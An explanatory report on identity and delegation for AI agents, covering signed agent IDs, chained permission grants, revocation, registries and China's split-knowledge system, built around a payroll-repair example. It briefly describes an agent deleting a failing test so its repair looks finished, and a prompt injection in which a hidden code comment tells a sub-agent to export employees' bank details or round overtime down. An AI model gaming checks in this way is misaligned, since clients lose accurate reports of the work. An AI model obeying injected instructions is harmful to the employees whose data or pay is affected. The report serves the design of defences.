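An agent ID would be a signed record attached to one running copy of an agent. Together with a signed grant from the principal, it would let the client's software check before each action whether the agent has permission and who gave it. Engineers could build most of this today from the standards websites already use for logins. But the ID and grant would not show whether the agent was working honestly, or whether the person who signed the grant was really in charge.

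### What the ID contains and who issues it

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The first half of the identifier names the system, so every copy of the consultant's agent would share it, and the second half is unique to one instance. The access keys that online services now give to software are more limited, because each works at only one service and usually identifies a user or a device rather than the agent. If one service blocked an agent's key, the agent could still use other services.

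Attributes are any information that might help someone decide whether to deal with the agent, such as past incidents, test results, its instructions or the agent that created it. They can describe a single instance or a wider group. An incident record for the payroll agent alone would be nearly empty, since that instance started this morning. A record covering every copy of the same system, or everything the same user has run, would give the client more information.

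For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes: a document that describes the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's name only where the stakes are high, and perhaps show it only to government authorities. Without the name, the payroll client would have to ask whoever keeps the record linking the ID to a person.

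The company that runs the agent would issue the ID, because it can usually see when a new session begins. In the payroll job, that company is the operator in Singapore. A principal who runs a model on private hardware has no such company. For that case, Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites use to prove their addresses, but they leave the details to later work. A principal who set up an ID this way might also write its attributes, in which case the client would have little reason to believe them.

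Before relying on an ID, the client has to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, that it belongs to this agent, and that the issuer is trustworthy. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first three. Chan and colleagues set aside whether the issuer is trustworthy and whether the attributes listed in the ID are accurate, though they note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

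### Digital signatures in plain words

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers. The signer keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the key and the document.

In a toy version of this, the consultant's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Software first reduces the text of the grant to a short number called a *hash*, here 2. To sign, it raises 2 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. To check the signature, the client's software raises 29 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash. If someone had changed a spending limit in the grant from $50 to $500, the hash would be a different number, say 5, and the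 check would fail.

Anyone can work out the private key in the toy example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys of this type typically use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has factored one that was properly made.

### The payroll job as a chain of grants

An ID identifies the agent but gives it no permission to do anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way to grant that permission by extending two existing standards: OAuth 2.0, which can let an app read someone's calendar without learning their password, and OpenID Connect, which adds logins to OAuth. The user logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a *delegation token*, a grant that can contain hashes of the user's ID and the agent's ID. Those hashes prevent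 anyone from using the token for a different agent.

In the payroll job, the freelance platform could act as the identity provider. The chain might then consist of these documents:

| Document | Who signs it | Who uses it | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The platform, after checking a passport | The consultant | The holder of this key passed an identity check |
| Agent ID | The operator | The main agent | Instance number, system, operator and start time |
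| First grant | The consultant | The main agent | May read and change one code repository for ten days, spend up to $50 on test servers and pass on part of this authority |
| Second grant | The main agent | The testing sub-agent | May read the same repository and run tests for one day, spend up to $10 and pass on nothing |

The sub-agent also has its own agent ID, which names the main agent as its creator. The consultant can pass on only the access that the client has allowed. If the client allowed access to the repository but not the live database, a grant that included the database would not be valid for it, even if the grant was correctly signed.

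When the testing sub-agent asks to open a file, the client's software checks that:

1. the platform signed the consultant's credential, and the client accepts that platform's identity checks;
2. the operator signed both agent IDs, the consultant signed the first grant and the main agent signed the second;
3. the second grant allows nothing that the first did not;
4. no document in the chain has expired, and nobody has revoked one;
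5. the sub-agent holds the private key that belongs to the second grant, which it shows by signing a fresh random number;
6. the request falls within the second grant and within what the client allowed the consultant.

Software can do all this in a fraction of a second and then log the request with the grants and both agents' IDs.

Many existing systems leave out the fifth check. NIST warns that common access tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who has them, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. DPoP, an existing OAuth extension, adds the missing proof that the sender holds the right key.

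The sixth check limits the damage if someone hijacks the agent. Suppose an attacker hides a comment in the code instructing the sub-agent to export every employee's bank details, and the sub-agent tries to comply. The client's software blocks the export because the grant covers only the repository. South and colleagues recommend building on limits like this, which restrict access to *resources* such as files and databases, because ordinary software can enforce them even when an attacker has tricked the AI.

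Limits on *tasks* are harder to enforce. The consultant wants the agent to repair the overtime rule and change nothing else, but access-control software cannot tell a repair from sabotage when both edit the same file. South and colleagues propose that the user write limits in plain English, a language model translate them into precise rules about resources, and the user approve the result. They concede that users may miss errors in the translation and that an attacker may manipulate the model. Asking for approval more often does not solve this, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

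Sub-agents raise the same difficulty one step further from the human. In South and colleagues' scheme, an agent that receives instructions in English replies with its own precise version of the limits, for example "read-only access" to a named set of records. The user or the main agent then approves and logs that version. If the main agent approves it, the consultant may never see what the sub-agent was allowed to do.

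### Why each grant has to be narrower

Suppose that grant *k* permits a set of actions *A*<sub>*k*</sub> until time *T*<sub>*k*</sub>, with a budget of *B*<sub>*k*</sub>. The next grant in the chain must then satisfy

*A*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>*k*</sub>, *T*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>*k*</sub> and *B*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ≤ *B*<sub>*k*</sub>.

A sub-agent may not have broader permissions, more time or more money than its parent. The client's software can check this by comparing the two documents.

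Comparing each sub-agent's grant with the main agent's $50 limit is not enough to enforce the budget. If the main agent gave each of its two sub-agents $30, both grants would pass, but together the sub-agents could spend $60. Someone has to keep a running total for the main agent and its sub-agents. The payment firm is the obvious candidate because it sees each purchase, whereas neither grant includes any information about the other.

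Existing access tokens were not designed for such chains. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal, they typically carry a fixed list of permissions. Where a chain exists at all, often only the issuer's own policy stops a later grant from exceeding an earlier one. An outsider such as the payroll client would have to trust the issuer to enforce that limit.

### Revoking a grant

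The consultant can end the grant before the ten days are up. In South and colleagues' design, a delegation token includes its conditions of validity, such as an expiry time or the address of a service that reports whether the token is still valid. If the consultant withdraws the first grant, the second fails too, because the client's software checks every document in the chain. The operator can also stop the agent, and the client can close the repository, without waiting for the consultant.

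Withdrawing a grant takes effect only when the client's software next checks for withdrawals. If it checks once an hour, a hijacked sub-agent may be able to keep working for most of an hour. The consultant's software could instead issue grants that last five minutes and renew them automatically, so that a withdrawn grant would stop working within five minutes even if the client's software never checked. The renewal service would then have to stay online for the whole ten days, or legitimate work would stop too. Withdrawing a grant also cannot recover data that the agent has already copied.

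A shared ID helps most when an agent misbehaves in several places at once. Chan and colleagues imagine a faulty agent that spams discussion forums and overloads other websites. Each site can block the agent separately, but if the sites all report the same ID to the operator, the operator can shut the agent down everywhere. Chan and colleagues admit that some operators may not respond.

### Following the chain back

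Suppose the overtime error surfaces in December, months after the operator deleted all three agents. An investigator starts from the client's log entry for the faulty change, which includes the agent's ID and its grant. If the testing sub-agent somehow made the change, the signature on the second grant leads to the main agent. The first grant leads to the consultant's credential, and the credential leads to the platform, which has the passport on file. This works without any agent running, as long as the documents survive. If the client's software recorded only "access allowed", the investigator can't trace the change this way.

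The chain shows who gave which permission, but not how the error arose. The consultant may have asked for a new rounding rule, or the main agent may have introduced it unprompted. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft proposal, would add records that let an investigator reconstruct the whole path from the user's intention to the action, including permissions that changed along the way. These records would be more useful in a dispute than the chain alone, but they would also contain much more of the consultant's and the client's private business.

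Chan and colleagues make modest claims for tracing. In one of their examples, an agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the linked IDs back to the user. The police might have found the user through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs may only have saved time. The scammer could also choose companies that issue no IDs, unless the telephone service refused to connect agents without one.

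### What a valid signature leaves open

If all six checks pass, the client knows that someone with the consultant's private key signed a grant, that the sub-agent holds the key to its own grant, and that the request is within the limits. In a dispute, that evidence would make it harder for the consultant to claim that a thief made the request.

The signature does not show who typed the instruction, so a straw principal can rent out a key along with an account and every check will pass. Chan and colleagues expect some owners to hesitate, because a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. North Korean remote-worker fraud gives little reason to expect this, since some Americans rented out their legal names, which are harder to replace than an agent ID.

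It also doesn't show whether an attacker has hijacked the agent. In the earlier example, the bank details were safe because the grant didn't cover them. If the hidden comment had told the main agent to round overtime down, the change would have gone through because the agent had permission to make it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could check an agent's history for planted instructions and add a certificate to the ID. In the payroll job, that third party would also read the client's code.

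Signatures cannot show that work is honest. An agent that deletes a failing test to make its repair look finished will still sign the deletion correctly, so the client has to test the repair.

Trusting IDs too much could also cause harm. If the ID system had a flaw, an attacker's agent could pass for somebody else's, and that person might lack the money or expertise to prove the agent wasn't theirs. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence. They recommend limited experiments in which services slow down agents without IDs but still admit them.

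### Copies, mergers, new models and short lives

If the operator copies a running agent along with its private key, both copies pass every check and the client's log shows one agent. Chan and colleagues propose that an agent keep its ID when the operator reloads it from a saved state, because its history still matters. They also propose that two branches that continue separately from the same point get separate IDs, both linked to the original. However, a user can evade the links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Special hardware can prevent a thief from copying a private key, but an operator that owns the hardware can still send a hundred agents' requests through it.

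When agents merge, Chan and colleagues would give the combined agent a new ID with links to its parts. They acknowledge that an operator will not notice if a user combines two companies' agents on a private computer.

When two sub-agents merge, it is harder to decide the merged agent's permissions than its name. Suppose one sub-agent may read salaries and the other may send files to an outside test server. Neither can leak the salaries on its own, but a merged agent with both permissions could. A cautious rule would give the merged agent only the permissions that both sub-agents had, and require the consultant to grant any others. In the NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues raise the related question of how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, but they do not answer it.

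Under Chan and colleagues' rules, the half of the identifier that names the system changes whenever the operator replaces the underlying model or trains it further. But the operator writes the identifier, and an operator that secretly swaps the model has a reason to keep the old identifier. The old signature stays valid because it covers the operator's statement, not the software. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could sign a second statement saying which model answered. If it runs on private hardware, the client would need a report signed by the computer's chip showing what the computer had loaded.

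Nobody can register an agent by hand if it exists for only a few seconds. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that a service decide once whether to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The service then does not reject an agent from that platform merely because the agent is new. The platform signs a statement that names the agent, and the service applies its own access rules. The platform never reuses an identifier, so an investigator in December could not confuse a deleted test agent with a later one. The draft covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves acting for a user to other mechanisms, so it would identify the testing sub-agent without linking it to the consultant.

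### Where the standards stand

The basic parts of an agent ID are finished standards in wide use, including OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and the formats for signed tokens, but the parts specific to agents are mostly proposals.

In the United States, NIST took comments on its concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November. NIST is now planning a project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and obtain permission. The main product would be a practical guide with worked examples rather than a standard. The project leaves consumers' own agents for later. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at ways to tie such an agent's login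 to its user's identity.

Most of the detailed proposals are at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may post a draft there, and an individual draft has no formal standing. If a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over the text, but the draft is still not a standard. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the OAuth group can discuss a proposal without having accepted it. Names can also confuse outsiders, since two unrelated proposals for authorising agents are both called AAuth (Flanagan, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, 2026).

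Web Bot Auth, which has an IETF working group behind it, aims to let websites verify automated visitors. The group was due to finish its main specifications by April 2026, according to the IETF's notice of its formation. In late July it was still discussing drafts under individual authors' names, according to the IETF's agenda (2026). One of these drafts would let a bot authenticate itself anonymously. A website's operator may need to know only that a visitor is a well-behaved bot, but the payroll client needs to know whom it can sue, so even a finished Web Bot Auth standard might be no use to the client.

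Another group, WIMSE, works on identities for software running across several systems and has adopted a draft called the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). WIMSE and the OAuth group met jointly at the IETF's 127th meeting in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the discussion centred on the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it, which OAuth has often blurred. Chan and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on that distinction, so the standards groups are still working on its first step. Flanagan adds that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and worries that shared identifiers would let companies piece together a person's activities across many services.

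The same meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation, called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had proposed it in May because agents increasingly act for users across several services and organisations. The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request on 6 July. The IETF's agenda for the November session excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover.

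| Status in early December 2026 | Work | What it offers the payroll client |
|---|---|---|
| Finished standards | OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, DPoP | A limited login that expires and works only with the right key |
| Draft adopted by a working group | AIMS | A way to identify running agents |
| Individual drafts before a working group | Web Bot Auth proposals | A way to recognise automated visitors |
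| Other individual drafts | Both AAuth proposals, *Workload Authorization Grant*, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, *Agent Auditing Architecture* | Permissions for agents, chains between companies, audit records |
| Exploratory session | AUDIT | Possible future work on tracing |
| Planned demonstration | NIST's project | Guidance on agents inside one enterprise |

The client could already use the finished standards to give the consultant's agent a ten-day login to one repository. Checking a grant that the agent wrote for its own sub-agent is harder, because the client and the operator in Singapore have no prior agreement about whose signatures to accept. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* describes this as the usual situation when an agent from one organisation uses another's systems.

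## Who should run a registry, and who may look behind an ID?

An agent ID is useful in a dispute only if someone keeps a record that links it to a person or company. In the payroll job, the freelance platform has that record because it checked the consultant's passport. Proposals for wider registries would make an independent body, a government or the principals themselves responsible for keeping the records. They also differ on how easily a client should be able to get the principal's name. The more careful designs hide the principal's identity during ordinary work but still let a court discover it. These designs offer much less protection against a government that can give orders to every record-keeper.

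A registry is simplest when an organisation runs it for its own agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said in August 2026 that the agencies needed a common identity system for the agents on their networks. The article calls this a digital "birth certificate" for each agent. The agencies planned to start testing tools in the autumn. On such a network the government is principal, operator and client at once, so no one needs to uncover who is behind an ID.

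Some companies run registries for agents that deal with outsiders. Alibaba Cloud's *My agents* requires customers to pass an identity check and prove that they control a web domain before they register an agent. They must register it through a web console, because software cannot register agents in real time. So the payroll agent could not register its testing sub-agent at the moment of creating it.

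### A licence plate for agents

The workshop that Gillian Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety held in August 2026 produced a fuller design for dealings between strangers. It uses *pairwise pseudonymous identifiers*, codes that tie an agent to a responsible person or company without revealing which one. "Pairwise" means each relationship gets its own code. The payroll client might know the consultant's agent as K7Q2, while a bakery that hires it to fix a website knows it as M4X9. The two clients cannot tell from the codes that they hired the same agent.

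Hadfield and colleagues do not say how to generate the codes, but the login standard OpenID Connect already has an option of this kind. A registry could compute

*code* = *H*(*a*, *c*, *s*),

where *a* is the agent's number in the registry, *c* identifies the client, *s* is a secret that only the registry knows, and *H* is a hash function, whose output nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. The same agent and client always produce the same code. The secret matters because without it the bakery could run every registry number through the function until one produced the payroll client's code.

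In the payroll job, the design would work as follows:

1. The consultant registers the agent with an independent registry, which ties it to the consultant.
2. The registry stores the agent's profile. Besides the principal, the permissions and the underlying models, the profile can list the tests those models have undergone and state what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The client decides how much to check. It can ignore the ID, confirm only that K7Q2 exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile.
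4. If the agent damages the pay records, the client sends K7Q2 to the registry, which can trace it to the consultant.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the code to a licence plate. Other drivers learn little from a plate, but a registry links it to the owner. For extra privacy, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data, including the link between K7Q2 and the consultant, in *escrow*. It would release the data only through legal process, after the agent had caused harm.

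The proposal is vague about who may learn the name of an agent's principal. In the licence-plate version, clients and other outsiders send the registry a request "as necessary", while in the escrow version they need legal process. If a request is enough, anyone who dislikes an agent can unmask its principal. Requiring a court order would leave the principal in effect anonymous in small disputes, because a client will not seek an order that costs $5,000 over a $2,000 contract. A registry could reduce this problem by forwarding the client's claim to the principal and revealing the name only if the principal did not answer within two weeks.

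Separate codes also make it harder to warn other clients. Chan and colleagues wanted websites to report a misbehaving agent under one shared ID, but the bakery wouldn't recognize K7Q2. The registry would have to collect complaints and add them to the profile, and somebody would have to decide which were fair.

Companies could adopt this design without a new law or government body, according to Hadfield and colleagues. That would make it quick to start, but nobody would be responsible for disciplining a careless registry. Even Britain's company register, which was backed by law, accepted an owner called "Mr XXXXXX".

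### A record split between two agencies

China has built a system that keeps the principal's name from the client, the platform and even the agency that registers the agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method *split-knowledge binding*. The paper predates the system's public launch, which was due between July and September 2026, and has no figures on its use. Its first author founded and runs a company with a share in the venture that operates the system, and the other authors work for state bodies involved in it. Their praise for the design therefore needs outside confirmation, but the weaknesses they admit are easier to believe because they had an interest in leaving them out.

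Suppose a consultant in Shanghai took the payroll job. The consultant first passes a face check with the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, say 4417, without the consultant's name to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The consultant then links the agent to this record, and the center issues a credential for the agent's public key. The agent uses the credential to prove to the client's software, for each action, that it acts for a verified principal. The client keeps these proofs as evidence.

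| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 4417 is the consultant | Which agents the consultant has |
| State Information Center | 4417 has this agent | Who 4417 is |
| China Internet Network Information Center, which issues agents' addresses | The agent's address and public key | Anything about the principal |
| Client | The agent's address, and that it has a verified principal | The reference number and the name |

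Only a court or law-enforcement authority may link an agent to the person behind it. It orders the center to hand over the number behind the agent, then orders the ministry to identify the person behind that number. A thief or corrupt employee at either agency would get only half of the information needed to make the link.

This separation depends on rules, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops the state from ordering both agencies to cooperate, even in bulk. Neither agency notifies the person behind the agent. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to review a complete trace. The split is also weaker in a police investigation. The Ministry of Public Security oversees China's police, so an investigator would need only the center's half from outside the ministry.

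The center can also block a principal's agents, without learning the principal's name, when authorised government agencies formally request it. This power needs oversight too, but He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may ask or how a blocked person could appeal.

The payroll client would have trouble using the system too. It cannot look up the principal itself, so it would have to persuade the Chinese authorities to run a trace. Even then, the trace might not show which agent broke the payroll software, because sub-agents that use the main agent's connection to the registry also share its private key, so their signatures look the same. A straw principal who passes the face check can also link any number of agents, because the check happens only once per person.

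He and colleagues conclude that such a design is defensible only where the law credibly limits the authority that traces people. They decline to judge whether China qualifies, but it is hard to see how it could, since its courts and police both work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

### Making it harder to unmask someone

Instead of relying on a rule that two agencies must cooperate, a registry could enforce cooperation with cryptography. In a *threshold* scheme, *n* institutions each hold part of a key, and any *k* of them together can reveal the name behind an ID. With five institutions and a threshold of three, an improper trace requires three to collude, but a legitimate trace fails if three refuse or go offline. Raising the threshold makes abuse harder but obstruction easier, because *n* − *k* + 1 institutions are enough to block a trace.

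He et al. concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better than China's design. They object that it requires institutions across a country to manage and replace keys, and that the state would probably appoint all of those institutions anyway. The second objection is weaker for a registry that works across borders. If the institutions were in Canada, Portugal and Singapore, no single government could compel all of them, though a client might wait months for them to agree.

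The EU's digital identity wallet leaves disclosure to the user, so the consultant would hold the credential and choose what to show each client. This protects the consultant from the record-keeper, but a client couldn't get the name of a consultant who refused to give it.

| Design | Who keeps the link to the principal | Who sees the name in ordinary use | How a client gets the name after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
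| Organisation's own network | The organisation | The organisation | It looks up the agent |
| Workshop design | An independent registry or escrow holder | The record-keeper, and clients allowed to see that part of the profile | A request or legal process |
| China's system | Two state agencies, half each | No one who also knows the agent | Only through the authorities, with two orders |
| Threshold scheme | Several institutions | Nobody | Enough institutions agree |
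| User-held wallet | The principal | Whoever the principal shows it to | The principal consents |

For the payroll contract, an independent registry with a clear and cheap disclosure procedure would serve the client best. The consultant might reasonably prefer a threshold scheme, especially for agents whose work is more personal than repairing software.

### What is in force in China

News coverage can give the impression that Chinese agents already need identity cards. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, used that phrase for a series of national standards. But these are "guiding" standards, as Sina's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) notes, so they do not oblige anyone to register an agent. Four separate measures are easy to confuse:

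| Measure | Status | What it means for agents |
|---|---|---|
| National online identity service | In force since 15 July 2025, voluntary | The rules cover people and do not mention agents |
| Agent interconnection standards, GB/Z 185-2026 | Published as guidance | A common format for registering and identifying agents |
| Policy opinions of 8 May 2026 | Issued, but registration platforms are only a proposal | Officials should "explore" such platforms |
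| Split-knowledge system | Built, with launch due by September 2026, voluntary | A verified but hidden principal for each agent |

The online identity service provides the ministry's half of the split-knowledge system. Its rules, the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), let people apply for a network number that contains no readable personal details. If a platform only has to verify a user, it receives the result of the check but not the identity document. The platform must give equal service to people who verify their identity another way. The accepted documents include Chinese identity cards and foreigners' permanent residence cards. A Portuguese passport is not on the list, so the original consultant probably could not register.

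The standards concern the agents themselves. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), registration providers verify an agent, give it a unique code and issue its credentials, which they can later suspend or revoke. The ministry's explanation does not mention any duty to tell a client who the agent's principal is.

Three government bodies issued the policy opinions, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Under the opinions, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the proposed platforms would hold information about an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. The opinions also call for filing requirements in sensitive sectors, while everyday office agents would rely more on self-assessment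 and the platforms' own rules. An agent that repairs payroll software would probably fall into the lighter category.

### Identifying the business first

All these registries need a reliable way to identify principals, and many principals are companies. Birch (2026) argues in *The Know-Your-Business Business* that nobody can know an agent until they know the business behind it. A client would have to confirm that the company exists, that a particular person has authority to act for it, and that this person authorised the agent to do this task. Birch adds that if the company's identity rests on PDFs from a shell company, the agent's credential identifies nobody, however well it is signed.

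The *Legal Entity Identifier*, or LEI, is the closest thing to a worldwide company ID. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had struggled to work out which firms were exposed to one another. Accredited issuers link each LEI to the company's name, address, registration and parent companies, and the company has to renew the data every year. Anyone can look up the company behind an LEI. This openness causes fewer privacy problems for companies than for people, because company registrations are largely public anyway.

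Few companies have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Birch puts the number of LEIs at just over three million, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million businesses. That is about one LEI for every 200 businesses. Most holders have one only because a regulation requires it, so a small firm that runs agents for freelancers probably would not have one.

An LEI is also only a reference, so a fraudster could copy one from a real company's public record. The newer *verifiable LEI* adds a signed credential that lets a company prove who it is and who holds which role in it. Birch wants a verified director to be able to use such a credential to give an agent limited authority, which a client's software could check in milliseconds. The components exist or are under development, but nobody has combined them. The European Commission has proposed business wallets that could hold LEIs and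 tax numbers. Companies would not have to use them, but public bodies would have to accept them within 24 months.

Birch's argument is convincing for the operator in Singapore, which is a company with its own customers. It applies less to the consultant in Portugal, who works alone and can be identified with a passport check. If the consultant formed a company in Wyoming, an LEI would confirm that the company existed but wouldn't name its human owner, because LEI records list only legal entities as parents.

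### Tracking people through their agents

An agent that runs someone's errands can leave a detailed record of that person's life. If it shows the same ID to a clinic, a bookshop and a recruiter, the three could combine their records and learn that the same person is ill, has been reading about employment law and wants a new job. Pairwise codes prevent this, as long as the agent does not reveal a phone number or delivery address.

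China's system does so only partly. The reference number stays hidden, but the agent's public address is the same everywhere, so services can combine what they know about that agent. The State Information Center can also link all of one person's agents, although it does not know the person's name. No ID scheme can hide what an agent's work reveals. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent that books one household's appointments identifies the family even without a registry.

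Even when an agent uses pseudonyms, a registry that client software contacts before every action learns which clients the agent works for and at what hours. Clients can avoid this by checking a signed credential on their own computers and downloading a full list of withdrawn credentials once a day, though withdrawals would then take effect more slowly.

A legal ban on tracking may not be enough. EU law forbids issuers of wallet credentials from tracking how people use them without permission, but He and colleagues point out that the planned formats show the same issuer signature every time a credential is used. An issuer that obtained a client's records could recognise its signature and work out whose credential it was.

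### Anonymous speech

If an employee used an agent to publish complaints about unpaid overtime, pairwise codes and escrow would keep the employee's name from the employer, unless the employer persuaded a court that the complaint was defamatory. These protections would do little for someone who criticises a government that controls the escrow. The human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the draft rules for China's online identity service would further restrict expression and hinder human rights defenders.

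The final rules make that service voluntary, and so far agent registration in China is voluntary too. But He and colleagues note that the pressure to register grows as more services demand a credential. They also warn of *function creep*, in which officials gain a power to trace serious criminals and later use it for minor offences or routine surveillance. Speech can suffer even before anyone is traced, because a writer who suspects that the police could identify them may decide not to publish.

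The better protection is to require no ID when an agent only publishes something. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for more consequential actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Under such a rule, the payroll agent would need an ID but the employee's agent would not. However, the exemption would also have covered the agent account that attacked an open-source maintainer early in 2026, because it too was only publishing, and the maintainer would still not have had the name of whoever was behind it.

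### Breaches of the register

A central register of principals would attract thieves, blackmailers and foreign intelligence services. Escrow alone only moves the data to another organisation's computers. Splitting the record helps more, though a quick calculation overstates how much.

Suppose that thieves have a 5% chance each year of copying any given database (an invented figure). If each agency holds half of the record, the chance that both lose their data in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the thieves can keep one half and wait for the other. Over ten years the chance that a given agency loses its data at least once is

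1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%,

and the chance that both do is about 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%. The split cuts the risk from 40% to 16%, and by less if the agencies use the same software or the same thieves target both. Changing the reference numbers every year would help only if the agencies deleted the old ones, and then nobody could trace an agent from an earlier year.

The most reliable protection is to store less. A registry that stores only the consultant's name, a contact address and the agent's number would lose far less in a breach than one with full profiles and a log of every client's queries.

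### People made to prove that they are not software

If agents can pass as people, websites will test people more often. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create friction for humans who have to show they are not agents. An agent ID does not help, because a visitor without one could be a human or an agent hiding what it is. A website that suspects every visitor without an ID shifts the burden to people who have never used an agent.

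One answer is a *personhood credential*, which a trusted issuer, such as a government, gives to each person at most once, perhaps after seeing them or their documents. The holder can prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. As with pairwise codes, each website sees a different pseudonym. A website can still enforce one account per person, because the same credential always produces the same pseudonym on that site. In a well-designed scheme, even the issuer cannot see where people use their credentials.

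This would answer much of the privacy objection, since visitors could prove once that they are human instead of repeatedly sending passport scans and solving puzzles. It would also limit operators, because one who wanted a hundred freelance accounts would need credentials from a hundred people. But the consultant could still hand the account to an agent, and the operator could rent credentials the way North Korean remote workers rent names.

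Some honest people would fail the check. He et al. raise this problem for China's face check, because face-recognition systems have worked less well for some demographic groups. People without suitable documents would also fail, so websites would need another way to let them in.

A personhood credential would not help the payroll client recover its money, because it hides who the holder is and, unlike the workshop's codes, usually offers no way to find out later. It suits a discussion forum that allows one vote per person. A contractor who asks for access to 300 employees' bank details should need a credential that can be traced to a name.

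## Should an agent work through a company of its own?

A company of its own would give an agent a legal name and a bank account, so the payroll client would have something to sue even if it could not find the consultant. This would help only if the company had enough money to cover the damage. The company could also leave the client worse off, because a consultant who signs the contract personally can owe the whole loss, while one who signs through a company usually risks only the money in it. Delaware and Argentina have proposals for companies run by AI agents, but neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

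### Why tracing the human may not be enough

*How to Count AIs* makes the fullest argument for such companies. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law needs *thin* identity, which ties each act of an agent to a human, but they doubt that punishing the human will prevent much harm. Even a careful consultant might not foresee that an agent would run a test on the live database, and watching its every step would defeat the purpose of using it. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's violence but not punish the employee.

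*Thick* identity identifies the agent itself, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds everyone blames on Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, she has no reason to stop. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty keeps the proceeds. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Similarly, a penalty on the main payroll agent will influence the testing sub-agent only if it also sets back the sub-agent's own goals. Nobody can reliably read those goals from the software, so Arbel and colleagues want a legal structure that gives agents a reason to sort themselves.

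### How the algorithmic corporation would work

Their proposed structure is the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. In the payroll job, it would work as follows:

1. The consultant forms the company. A public registry records its owner, its number and the public key for checking its signatures.
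2. The main agent receives the master key, which lets it spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
3. The main agent gives its sub-agents limited tokens, much like the grants that accompany an agent ID.
4. The client's software checks each signature and its limits against the registry.
5. Any act that carries the company's valid signature counts as the company's own.

The company could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor. The client could therefore claim for its overwritten pay records without finding out which of the three agents was responsible.

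Under the same rule, the company has legally done nothing without a signature, so a sub-agent that used a shared password could damage the database without legally involving the company. To prevent this, the client would have to refuse unsigned requests. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public, partly for this kind of reason. They are less clear about privacy. They want owners to disclose their identities and record transfers publicly, but they also write that a credential need not reveal the human principal to the client in ordinary dealings.

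### Would scarce money keep the agents in line?

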